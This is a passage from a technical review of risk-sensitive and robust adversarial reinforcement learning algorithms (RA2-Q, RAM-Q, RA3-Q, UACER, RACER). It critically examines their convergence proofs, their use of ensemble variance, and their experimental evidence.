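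$$\rho_b\left(r_0 + \gamma\,\rho_b\left(r_1 + \gamma\,\rho_b(r_2 + \dots)\right)\right)$$

Shen and colleagues state this nested objective explicitly.

Without discounting, the two objectives would agree. With discounting they differ, because of the identity

$$\rho_b(\gamma X) = \gamma\,\rho_{\gamma b}(X)$$

An agent that cares about the total return is less risk-averse about outcomes further in the future. Its effective risk aversion for a gamble $k$ steps away is $\gamma^k b$, whereas the nested version applies the full $b$ at every step.

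The two objectives can lead to different actions. Let $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that in ten steps the agent must choose between a certain 0.7 and the gamble that pays 0 or 2. Under the nested objective, the gamble is worth 0.57, so the agent takes the 0.7. Under the total return, the effective risk aversion is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and the gamble is worth 0.83, so the agent should gamble.

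If the same choice came up immediately, the 0.7 would be the better choice under both objectives. The best action for the total return therefore depends on how much time has passed, and a table with one entry per state and action can't represent that unless the state includes the elapsed time. Exponential utility keeps plans consistent over time, but only if the agent continues to discount from the original start.

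*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) claims to present the first Q-learning-style algorithms that optimise exponential utility in discounted problems. This is consistent with the reading that the earlier rule solves a different problem. The step-by-step objective is still a reasonable form of caution, and its convergence proof still holds.

### RA2-Q and the vanishing penalty

Gao and colleagues combine the utility function with ensembles and adversaries in different ways. Three of their algorithms matter most here.

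| Algorithm | Ensemble | Adversary | What Gao and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA2-Q | yes | no | every table converges to the same values |
| RAM-Q | no | yes | convergence to an equilibrium, under strong conditions |
| RA3-Q | yes | yes | nothing while both agents learn |

RA2-Q trains $k$ tables with the rule above. After each transition, it draws a Poisson number with mean 1 for every table and updates only the tables whose number is exactly 1, so each table learns from a different random subset, about 37% of the data. The agent chooses actions the way RARARL's protagonist does in training, but with tables in place of heads.

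The convergence proof considers each table separately. Each follows Shen and colleagues' rule, so it converges to that rule's unique solution. The tables therefore all converge to the same values, their variance goes to zero, and the penalty disappears for any $\lambda$. In the gamble between 0 and 2, every table converges to 0.566, which is below the expected value of 1 only because of $b$.

The guarantee for RA2-Q thus applies to the utility function, and it holds because the ensemble penalty becomes irrelevant. Gao and colleagues introduce the penalty to steer the agent towards more stable actions during training, not as a permanent measure of risk. This role is narrower than the one Pan and colleagues give it, and it is consistent with the theory.

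### RAM-Q and its equilibrium condition

RAM-Q adds an adversary that moves at the same time as the protagonist. Each agent has a table with an entry for every state and every pair of actions. In each state, the algorithm treats the two tables as the payoffs of a small game and computes an equilibrium, usually in mixed strategies. Both agents play this equilibrium except when exploring.

This procedure adds a utility function to Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman introduced in 1998. Gao and colleagues mention multiple tables in their summary of RAM-Q, and the pseudocode lists the number of models as an input, but the updates use one table per agent and no ensemble variance.

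Let $x$ and $y$ be the equilibrium strategies in the next state. The prediction errors are

$$\delta_P = r_P + \gamma\,x^\top Q_P(s')\,y - Q_P(s,a,b'), \qquad \delta_A = r_A + \gamma\,x^\top Q_A(s')\,y - Q_A(s,a,b')$$

where $a$ and $b'$ are the two agents' actions. With risk parameters $b$ and $c$, the updates are

$$Q_P \leftarrow Q_P + \alpha\left(1 - e^{-b\delta_P}\right), \qquad Q_A \leftarrow Q_A + \alpha\left(e^{c\delta_A} - 1\right)$$

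The protagonist is risk-averse and the adversary risk-seeking.

The convergence theorem requires the equilibrium of each small game to be one of two kinds at every stage of training. Either it gives both agents the highest payoffs they could get from any pair of strategies, or each agent would gain if the other departed from it. This condition is hard to check in advance because it concerns tables that the algorithm hasn't produced yet.

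In a zero-sum setting, however, the condition holds automatically. Suppose that $r_A = -r_P$, that the risk parameters mirror each other ($c = b$), and that both tables start at zero. Then $Q_A = -Q_P$ at every stage. This is true at the start, because both tables are zero. If it is true before an update, then

$$\delta_A = -r_P - \gamma\,x^\top Q_P(s')\,y + Q_P(s,a,b') = -\delta_P$$

and so the adversary's correction is

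$$e^{b\delta_A} - 1 = e^{-b\delta_P} - 1 = -\left(1 - e^{-b\delta_P}\right)$$

This is the negative of the protagonist's correction. Both agents use the same learning rate and change the same entry, so their tables remain negatives of each other after the update and, by induction, throughout training.

Every small game is then zero-sum, so neither agent can lose when the other departs from equilibrium. This is the second kind of equilibrium, which also allows a departure that leaves the other agent's payoff unchanged. The remaining requirements are the usual ones of finite sets, continued exploration and a utility function with bounded slope. If engineers cut off the exponential function at extreme values, they must do so symmetrically for the two agents.

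The second table is redundant in this case, and RAM-Q becomes Littman's minimax-Q with a utility function applied to the prediction error. The derivation also shows that the adversary is exactly as risk-seeking as the protagonist is risk-averse, so the two compete over one quantity. Equal risk weights could not achieve this in RARARL, which uses separate ensembles.

RAM-Q applies its utility function to chance in the environment but takes a plain average over the agents' own random choices, so it ignores the risk those choices create. In the game beside the wall, the reward is certain once both moves are known, so the table learns the rewards 4, 0 and −12 whatever the value of $b$. The car still steers left 80% of the time and has a 4% chance of hitting the wall. If the exponential utility applied to the outcome of the whole game, with $b = 0.1$, the car would steer left about 89% of the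 time.

### Why trading breaks the symmetry

Gao and colleagues designed their agents for a stock market, where each agent's reward is the change in its portfolio's value since the previous step. If both agents hold shares and the price rises, both gain. Other traders can absorb the losses, so the two agents' rewards need not add up to zero.

The condition on equilibria can then fail. For example, suppose two traders earn nothing unless they push the price in the same direction. If both buy, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1, and if both sell, these payoffs are reversed.

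Buying together is an equilibrium, but it isn't the best outcome for both traders, because the second would prefer selling together. Neither trader gains if the other departs from it, because both then earn 0. Selling together fails both conditions in the same way. The mixed equilibrium, in which each trader earns two thirds on average, also satisfies neither condition.

Designers could restore the symmetry by giving the adversary the negative of the protagonist's reward instead of its own trading profit. Gao and colleagues don't say that they did this in their experiment. They acknowledge that a trading market may have no suitable equilibrium and that the condition breaks easily during training. They offer RA3-Q as the practical alternative.

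### RA3-Q expects a helpful adversary

RA3-Q gives each agent an ensemble of value tables over pairs of actions, one from each agent. Each agent's updates combine RARARL's variance terms with a utility function. To avoid solving a game at every step, each agent finds the pair with the highest modified value in its own table and takes its own action from that pair. The learning target also uses the maximum over both agents' actions.

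As written, this rule has the protagonist plan as if the adversary would help it. In the game beside the wall, if steering right while the adversary pushes left earned 5 instead of 4, that would become the highest entry in the protagonist's table, and the car would steer right. The highest entry in the adversary's table is 12, for pushing right while the car steers right, so the adversary would push right and the car would hit the wall.

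More training doesn't help. The protagonist learns the correct value of −12 for that pair of moves, but taking the maximum over both actions discards it. All the tables hold the same values, so the variance penalty is zero. This maximum appears in the action rule, the updates and the accompanying proof, so it is unlikely to be a misprint.

Gao and colleagues give no guarantee for two agents that learn together, which is unsurprising, since even RARL can fail on a system with one state variable. They argue that the protagonist's tables converge to the best response if the adversary's policy is fixed. The tables do converge, but the equation that holds in the limit still contains a maximum over the adversary's actions. The values therefore assume that from the next step on, the adversary chooses the actions that are best for the protagonist. To get the best response, the algorithm would have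 to maximize over the protagonist's actions alone and treat the fixed adversary as part of the environment.

### The trading test

The experiments used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, to replay real trading data for a single stock. Once a second, an agent could buy or sell at one of six limit prices or do nothing. Its state consisted of the number of shares it held and the imbalance between the volumes of buy and sell orders. Tables are practical for a state space this small. But the state leaves out the price history, so the next state may depend on information the agent doesn't have. The convergence proofs assume there is no such dependence.

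Gao and colleagues trained RA2-Q and RA3-Q under the same conditions, then disturbed the market by adding either the adversary trained with RA3-Q or noise traders, which don't learn. They measured performance over 80 experiments by the Sharpe ratio, roughly the average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit.

| Agent | Sharpe ratio with the trained adversary | Sharpe ratio with noise traders |
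|---|---|---|
| RA2-Q | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| RA3-Q | 0.93 | 1.07 |

RA3-Q outperformed RA2-Q in both tests, with a much larger lead against the adversary. But only RA3-Q had trained against that adversary. Gao and colleagues state this weakness explicitly, and the RARARL experiment may have had it too. The test with noise traders is fairer, and RA3-Q's lead in that test was only 0.12.

They report no measure of spread. If each figure is a ratio calculated across 80 independent runs with roughly normal profits, its standard error is about $\sqrt{(1 + S^2/2)/80}$, where $S$ is the ratio. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.19 in the test with noise traders and 0.18 in the test with the adversary. Under these assumptions, the lead of 0.12 could easily be due to chance, but the lead of 0.41 probably isn't.

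Both agents had ensembles and utility functions, so this comparison is about the adversary. Another experiment is more informative about the ensemble. When RA2-Q and Shen and colleagues' single-table method traded in the same market, RA2-Q had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80 and the single-table agent 0.73. When both traders used the same method, the ratios were 1.03 for RA2-Q and 0.91 for the single table. These are averages over 80 simulations, again reported without a spread. They are consistent with the idea that a vanishing penalty can help during training.

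A fourth algorithm, RA2.1-Q, had the highest ratio of all, 2.22 when both traders used it. It has no convergence guarantee either.

### Guarantees beyond tables

Theory for zero-sum games with large state spaces has since advanced. In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) study games in which the transition probabilities may also differ from those seen in training. One player maximises the reward, while the other player and "Nature" minimise it. Nature picks the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the nominal ones. It incurs no penalty for changing the probabilities within that distance, unlike the imaginary adversary behind exponential utility.

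Their algorithm learns from play in the nominal environment. It doesn't need to sample the worst case, because it rewrites the worst-case expectation as a regression problem that can be solved with nominal data. It then keeps every candidate value function that fits fresh data well enough, picks the one with the most optimistic value for the starting state, and solves a small game in each state to obtain the two policies. In a fraction $p$ of episodes, it replaces one player's policy with a best response to the other's, so that the data include situations that arise only when a player deviates from its policy.

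Zhou and Wei bound the *regret* over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^* - V^{\mu_k,\nu_k}\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the robust minimax value and $V^{\mu_k,\nu_k}$ the worst-case value of the policies in episode $k$. For general function classes, the bound has the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) \lesssim H + \frac{1}{1-p}\left[\tilde O\left(H B\sqrt{dK}\right) + K\left(H\epsilon_1 + H\epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3 + pH\right)\right]$$

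Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $d$ measures the complexity of the function class, and $B$ bounds the loss in the regression. The three errors come from the regression, solving the small games inexactly, and a function class that can't represent the answer. If all three are zero and $p$ shrinks as $K$ grows, the average regret per episode goes to zero.

The result depends on four main assumptions:

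- Applying one step of the worst-case recursion to any function in the class gives another function in the class.
- The regression can approximate the worst-case expectation from nominal data.
- The worst case never leads to situations missing from the data, and it makes none of them more frequent than in the data by more than a fixed factor.
- The algorithm can solve the small game in each state almost exactly.

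The third assumption excludes crashes that don't appear in the agent's data, so the agent can't prepare for them. It can still prepare for a crash that is ten times as common as in its data.

The general theorem also assumes that the statistical errors are as small as the proof requires. Zhou and Wei verify this for more specific classes, including tables, weighted sums of fixed features, and certain kernel methods. In the linear case, if the best-response episodes are the only source of varied data, the regret grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. Halving the average regret then takes about eight times as many episodes, rather than four.

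Low regret doesn't mean that the players have found an equilibrium. In the game beside the wall, suppose the learner produces a car that always steers right and an adversary that always pushes left. The reward is 4 and the game's value is 0.8, so the pair lowers the total regret by 3.2. But the pair isn't an equilibrium, because an adversary that pushed right would send the car into the wall every time. Zhou and Wei point out this limitation and leave open whether the players converge to an equilibrium.

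The theory also requires both players to share one payoff. If each player prepared for the worst case of its own reward, the worst cases would differ and the game would no longer be zero-sum. RAM-Q avoids this problem only when the adversary's attitude to risk mirrors the protagonist's.

The experiments are small. On a linear game with eight features, the main version returned 0.239, compared with 0.230 for a baseline that apparently has robustness switched off, over ten paired random seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.0007 to 0.0182. For a second setting of the algorithm, the interval includes zero.

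The linear and kernel results don't apply to a network like RARARL's, because its features change during training. The general theorem could apply, but someone would first have to show that the network's value functions satisfy the closure assumption and that its training data cover the worst case.

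## Whether the protagonist should avoid, seek or suppress ensemble variance

RARARL's protagonist avoids actions on which its value estimates disagree. Two later methods for robust adversarial learning, both from one group at Tsinghua University, treat disagreement differently. UACER (December 2025) makes the protagonist favour these actions, most strongly early in training. RACER (September 2026) trains the estimates to disagree less and measures risk by the robot's posture and speed instead. Both are actor-critic methods, whose standard form already penalises disagreement.

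### Actor-critic learning and the lower of two estimates

The racing car's deep Q-network compares nine moves and picks the one with the highest Q-value. A robot whose motors accept any force within a range has no such list to compare. Actor-critic methods therefore train two kinds of network. The *critic* estimates Q-values, and the *actor* is the policy, which takes the state and produces an action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, while the critic learns from the target

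$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the actor would take in the next state and $\bar Q$ is a delayed copy of the critic. UACER and RACER both use soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random.

*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weakness of this arrangement is that the actor exploits the critic's errors. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. The target then passes this excess back to earlier states.

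SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate for each action. If their errors are independent, both critics overrate a given action only one time in four, and the estimated value of the action that looks best averages 9.875, slightly below the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, argues that underestimation is safer than overestimation, since underestimation may slow learning, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear to have high value.

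The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

An ordinary SAC agent learns from the lower of its two critics' estimates, which equals their mean minus half the gap between them. Half the gap is also their standard deviation under RARARL's variance formula, so SAC subtracts one standard deviation of disagreement in its learning target, where RARARL has no penalty.

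The lowest of several critics' estimates becomes more pessimistic as critics are added. *UNIQ* gives the expected reduction as a multiple of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a single critic's errors. For independent, normally distributed errors, the multiple is about 0.56 with two critics, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

### UACER adds the disagreement

In UACER, each player has one actor and five critics. Wu and colleagues combine the critics' estimates as

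$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15$$

where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation across the critics, $n$ is the current round of training and $N$ the total number of rounds. The weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.34 halfway through and 0.19 at the end.

The adversary uses the same formula with its own critics and the negated reward. UACER and RARARL therefore both make the adversary seek disagreement among value estimates, but they treat the protagonist differently. In the earlier example, a car can stay in the middle of the road, where the estimates are close to 1.0, or cut the corner, where they are widely scattered. If the mean for the corner is 0.7, UACER initially scores the corner at 1.82 and the middle at 1.07, so the car tries the corner. With the same estimates at the end of training, the scores would be 0.92 and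 1.01, and the car would keep to the middle.

Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary already makes good actions look bad. A protagonist that also marks down every uncertain action may never learn which ones work. A bonus for ensemble variance encourages it to try uncertain actions, and reducing the bonus's weight over time lets it rely increasingly on the ensemble mean.

The strongest reason for doubt is where the bonus acts. UACER adds it to the learning target as well as to the actor's objective, so it accumulates, just as a penalty would. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant disagreement of 1, even the final weight of 0.19 raises the learned values by

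$$0.19 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 19$$

In these tasks the reward per step is at most 1, so no discounted return can exceed 100.

The critics' disagreement may also include noise unrelated to missing data. To keep the critics different, Wu and colleagues give them separate random starting weights and pick each layer's activation function at random "during forward propagation". If the program makes a new random choice on every pass, the critics will keep disagreeing however much data they have.

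### What the UACER experiments compare

On the four control tasks described earlier, UACER had the highest mean returns against newly trained adversaries. Wu and colleagues also measured how much performance dropped from one evaluation to the next over the 200 rounds of training. The average drop on the pole task was 17% for UACER and 36% for QARL, the curriculum method that UACER builds on. UACER had the smallest drops on three tasks but ranked fifth of six methods on Cheetah-Run.

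These results are for the full method, which combines five critics, randomised networks and the bonus. To isolate the effect of optimism, Wu and colleagues trained three pessimistic versions. Two subtracted the standard deviation, with a weight that fell from 1 to 0 in one and rose from 0 to 1 in the other. The third used the lowest of the five estimates. In tests with altered mass and friction, the optimistic version did better than all three on every task.

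This is direct evidence against strong pessimism in an adversarial game, but it doesn't test RARARL's rule. Since both players use the same formula, the pessimistic versions apparently made the adversary cautious too. RARARL instead pairs a cautious protagonist with an adversary that seeks disagreement, and it doesn't include the variance in the target. The pessimistic versions were also severe. The lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the options did not include a mild fixed penalty of, say, 0.2.

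Comparing optimism with the plain mean would help to show whether optimism is useful or whether removing pessimism is enough. Wu and colleagues report this comparison for only one task, Hopper-Hop, where a bonus that declined over time beat both the plain mean and a constant bonus with weight 1. This supports temporary optimism on that task.

### An average of five is still an estimate

Wu and colleagues support the bonus with a theorem. They assume that each critic's estimate is correct on average and has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$, and conclude that, as the number of training rounds grows, the expected error of $Q_E$ falls to at most $\beta_{\min}\sigma$, where $\beta_{\min}$ is the constant 0.15 in the weight. The error is supposed to vanish as $\beta_{\min}$ approaches zero.

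The proof fails at its first step, which treats the mean of the critics as equal to the true Q-value. An estimate can be correct on average and wrong every time. Suppose each of five critics is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, so that $\sigma = 1$. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, the mean is off by 1 in two, by 0.6 in ten and by 0.2 in twenty. Its average error is

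$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.2}{32} = 0.375$$

This already exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.15, and adding the bonus cannot reduce it, because the errors are as likely to be positive as negative.

For any five independent, unbiased critics, the expected error of the mean can be as large as $\sigma/\sqrt5$, or about $0.45\sigma$. More training reduces this error only if it reduces $\sigma$, and the theorem does not assume that. A correct bound at the end of training is

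$$\mathbb{E}\,|Q_E - Q^*| \le \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt5} + 0.19\right)\sigma \approx 0.64\,\sigma$$

The second term is 0.19 instead of 0.15 because the weight depends on the fraction of training completed. It ends at 0.19 whether training lasts 200 rounds or 200,000.

It is also doubtful that the critics' errors are independent and unbiased. All five critics learn from the same target and the same replay buffer, so their errors tend to be similar. If the correlation between any two critics' errors is 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean's error is $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.45\sigma$ for independent errors. The critics are also probably biased, because their target contains a bonus that is never negative.

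Wu and colleagues also state that UACER inherits convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL and its successors, although RARL has no such general guarantee. UACER's experimental results do not depend on this theoretical claim, but they are the only support for its bonus.

### RACER protects a robot that is about to fall

The same researchers took a different approach in Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. RACER changes the adversary's reward to

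$$r_A = -\left(r + R(s)\right)$$

where $r$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ measures physical danger. For the walking robot, $R$ grows as the torso drops below a height of 1.2, as the body tilts, and as the speed rises above 2. The idea is to discourage the adversary from repeatedly knocking the robot over, since falls teach it little about running.

Suppose an upright robot earns 0.8 per step and has no risk, so the adversary receives −0.8. If the adversary topples it, the reward falls to 0 but the risk rises to 2, and the adversary receives −2. If it only makes the robot stumble, with a reward of 0.3 and a risk of 0.1, it receives −0.4. The stumble is the best result for the adversary, and it also gives the robot a chance to practise recovering.

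The two players' rewards now add up to $-R(s)$, so the game is no longer zero-sum when there is risk. Adding $R(s)$ to the protagonist's reward would make it zero-sum again, but would reward the robot for falling. RACER leaves the protagonist's reward unchanged, so the theorem that max-min equals min-max doesn't apply to the game it trains on, even with finite states and actions.

The risk measure depends on human judgement about each machine, and some choices are odd. In the standard version of Walker-Run, the robot earns the full reward only at 8 metres per second, so a robot that runs well is far above the risk threshold for speed. This gives the adversary an extra incentive to slow it down. Wu and colleagues say that training adjusts the weights of the different risks, but they don't specify which player's objective determines them. If it were the adversary's, the weights would shrink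 as far as the constraints allow, because every risk term lowers the adversary's reward.

A test on Walker-Run supports the basic idea. Over five seeds, training went best when the adversary weakened its attacks in risky states, less well when it ignored risk, and worst when it strengthened its attacks in those states. Unlike ensemble variance, this measure can detect danger in a familiar situation where every critic agrees, but only if the designers included that danger in the measure.

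### RACER's penalty on disagreement

RACER has two critics for each player and keeps the lower estimate in the target. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary drives the critics apart, which turns this ordinary precaution into a large underestimate. If the critics differ by 10, the lower one is 5 below their mean. They therefore add a penalty to the critics' training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

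Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is the average size of the Q-values and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Unlike RARARL's risk weight, it changes how the critics learn and doesn't directly affect the choice of actions.

As published, the penalty is almost too small to matter. Suppose the Q-values average 50, the critics differ by 10, and the target lies halfway between them. The gradient of the ordinary squared error for each critic is $2 \times 5 = 10$. The gradient of the penalty is

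$$0.0001 \times \frac{10}{2 \times 50} = 0.00001$$

which is a million times smaller. The division by $S$ doesn't make the penalty insensitive to the scale of the rewards either, although that is its purpose. If every reward is ten times as large, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so the penalty matters even less.

The results for different weights look much as they would if the penalty had no effect. On Walker-Run, the mean return was 214 with no penalty, 239 with a weight of 0.00001, 264 with 0.0001, 205 with 0.001 and 216 with 0.01. The standard deviations were between 46 and 56, across five seeds each. The penalty could work best at a moderate weight, but chance could easily produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues also chose the best weight on the same tasks they used for the main results.

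RACER's critics also disagreed less during training than QARL's, but the gentler adversary in that comparison could have reduced disagreement without any penalty. In a separate test of the two components, the penalty alone appeared to smooth the learning curves, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

Even an effective penalty would have a drawback, because two critics that agree can both be wrong, and forcing them to agree removes a warning that a cautious agent could have used. A result from ordinary reinforcement learning also shows that steadier estimates don't always produce better behaviour. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, on a two-legged walker. An automatic check for runaway Q-values flagged 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 with normalised critics. But in the pairs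 of runs where the check flagged neither version, the normalised one got only about a third as much reward.

### Comparing the three methods

The RACER and UACER papers share many baseline results and train a new adversary against each frozen protagonist in the same way, so their returns on the two shared tasks can be compared. The table shows the mean return and its spread.

| Task | Best earlier adversarial method | RACER | UACER |
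|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 (RARL) | 300 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Cheetah-Run | 293 ± 42 (QARL) | 310 ± 27 | 313 ± 30 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 (RARL) | 190 ± 191 | not tested |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.3 ± 0.6 (QARL) | 498.5 ± 0.3 | not tested |

RACER has a higher mean than the earlier methods on all four tasks, but none of its leads is large compared with the variation between seeds. Its largest relative lead is on Hopper-Stand, where this variation is as large as the mean. On Cartpole-Balance, the best methods are all close to the maximum of 500.

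The UACER paper labels the spread a standard error and the RACER paper labels it a standard deviation, but the shared baseline figures are identical to three decimal places, so at least one label must be wrong, probably the UACER paper's.

The RACER paper neither cites UACER nor compares the two methods. UACER's mean on Walker-Run is 42 points higher than RACER's, about twice the standard error of the difference if the spreads are standard deviations. The methods are nearly equal on Cheetah-Run. UACER does slightly better on these two tasks, but this doesn't show that seeking disagreement is better than suppressing it, because UACER also has more critics and RACER has a different adversary.

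Both papers cite RARARL, and the RACER paper explains how its own measure of risk differs, but neither reports a test against RARARL, which would have required adapting it to continuous actions. As a result, no experiment directly compares the three ways of handling disagreement.

### Exploring, estimating and acting with care

Work outside adversarial games suggests that much of the conflict comes from using one rule for several purposes. An agent gathering experience in a simulator benefits from trying uncertain actions, because a crash there does little harm. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) identifies underestimated values as a main cause of poor data collection when the actor network is small, which supports UACER's objection to pessimism.

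However, an exploration bonus can influence which actions the agent chooses without entering the learned values. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026), a separate ensemble learns to predict random value functions whose true values are already known. The agent uses the largest prediction error as a bonus when choosing an action, but the main Q-values never include it. The bonus is high for unfamiliar actions and can shrink to zero as the predictions improve. The method outperformed Bootstrapped DQN on several classic exploration tasks. RARARL's adversary similarly uses its bonus only to choose actions.

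Learning targets call for more restraint. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports that taking the lower of two critics was crucial for stable training, even though its critics predict whole distributions of returns. Werge and colleagues let the algorithm set the degree of pessimism itself. They use

$$\text{target: } \mu + \bar\kappa\,\delta, \qquad \text{actor: } \mu + \kappa\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics, and training adjusts $\bar\kappa$ and $\kappa$ separately. The target's weight became negative, while the actor's usually stayed near zero or became positive. The algorithm was thus cautious about the values it learned from and neutral or optimistic about the actions it favoured.

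With ten critics and ten seeds, this adaptive method had the highest mean return on 10 of 14 control tasks. The version of SAC that used the lowest of ten estimates scored less than 10 points on six of them. REDQ, which uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics' estimates for its target and the mean estimate for its actor, came close to the adaptive method on most tasks. Strong pessimism can therefore ruin learning where mild pessimism works well. This could also explain why UACER's pessimistic versions failed, without assuming that the target needs to be optimistic.

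The learned weights are only indirect evidence about exploration, because the algorithm sets them to make its estimates consistent with one another, not to maximise the return. Its convergence theorem also covers only a very narrow range for the target's weight, from about −0.009 to 0.009 with ten critics and a discount factor of 0.99.

Other methods separate the roles by using two actors. In *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), an optimistic actor gathers data while a pessimistic one supplies the actions for the learning targets. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* (2023) also combines optimistic exploration with pessimistic exploitation, and reports improvements in 14 of 18 settings on one set of tasks. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) controls optimism and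 pessimism separately and finds that the best degree of each depends on the task.

Caution makes the most sense where a mistake has serious consequences. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it while the agent is in use. Several critics predict the future safety cost of an action, and a shield uses the highest prediction, so one low estimate can't make the action look safe. RARARL instead penalises disagreement in the simulator and chooses actions by the plain mean afterwards.

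*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) also trains a cautious policy, but without altering the learned values. It uses five critics to predict safety costs and penalises their disagreement only when updating the actor, so the critics' targets contain no penalty. The finished agent needs only the actor. Hou and colleagues stress that disagreement is neither the variance of outcomes nor proof that an action is unsafe. They are more careful here than Pan and colleagues, who describe disagreement as risk.

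The experiments compared seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each. No competing method had both a higher mean return and a lower average cost in the worst runs on any task, but disagreement among the critics may have contributed little to this. With the default settings, the formula adds only about 0.002 times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates to an action's estimated cost, so the standard deviation would have to exceed 400 to raise that cost by one.

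For the racing car, this evidence favours letting the protagonist try moves its ensemble disagrees about in the simulator, keeping its learning targets mildly pessimistic, and penalising disagreement when it drives on a real road. The adversary never drives on a real road, so it doesn't need that penalty. UACER's results and the work outside adversarial games suggest different answers on whether mildly pessimistic targets still help when an adversary keeps changing the data. An experiment could settle this by varying the protagonist's target while leaving the adversary and both players' exploration unchanged.
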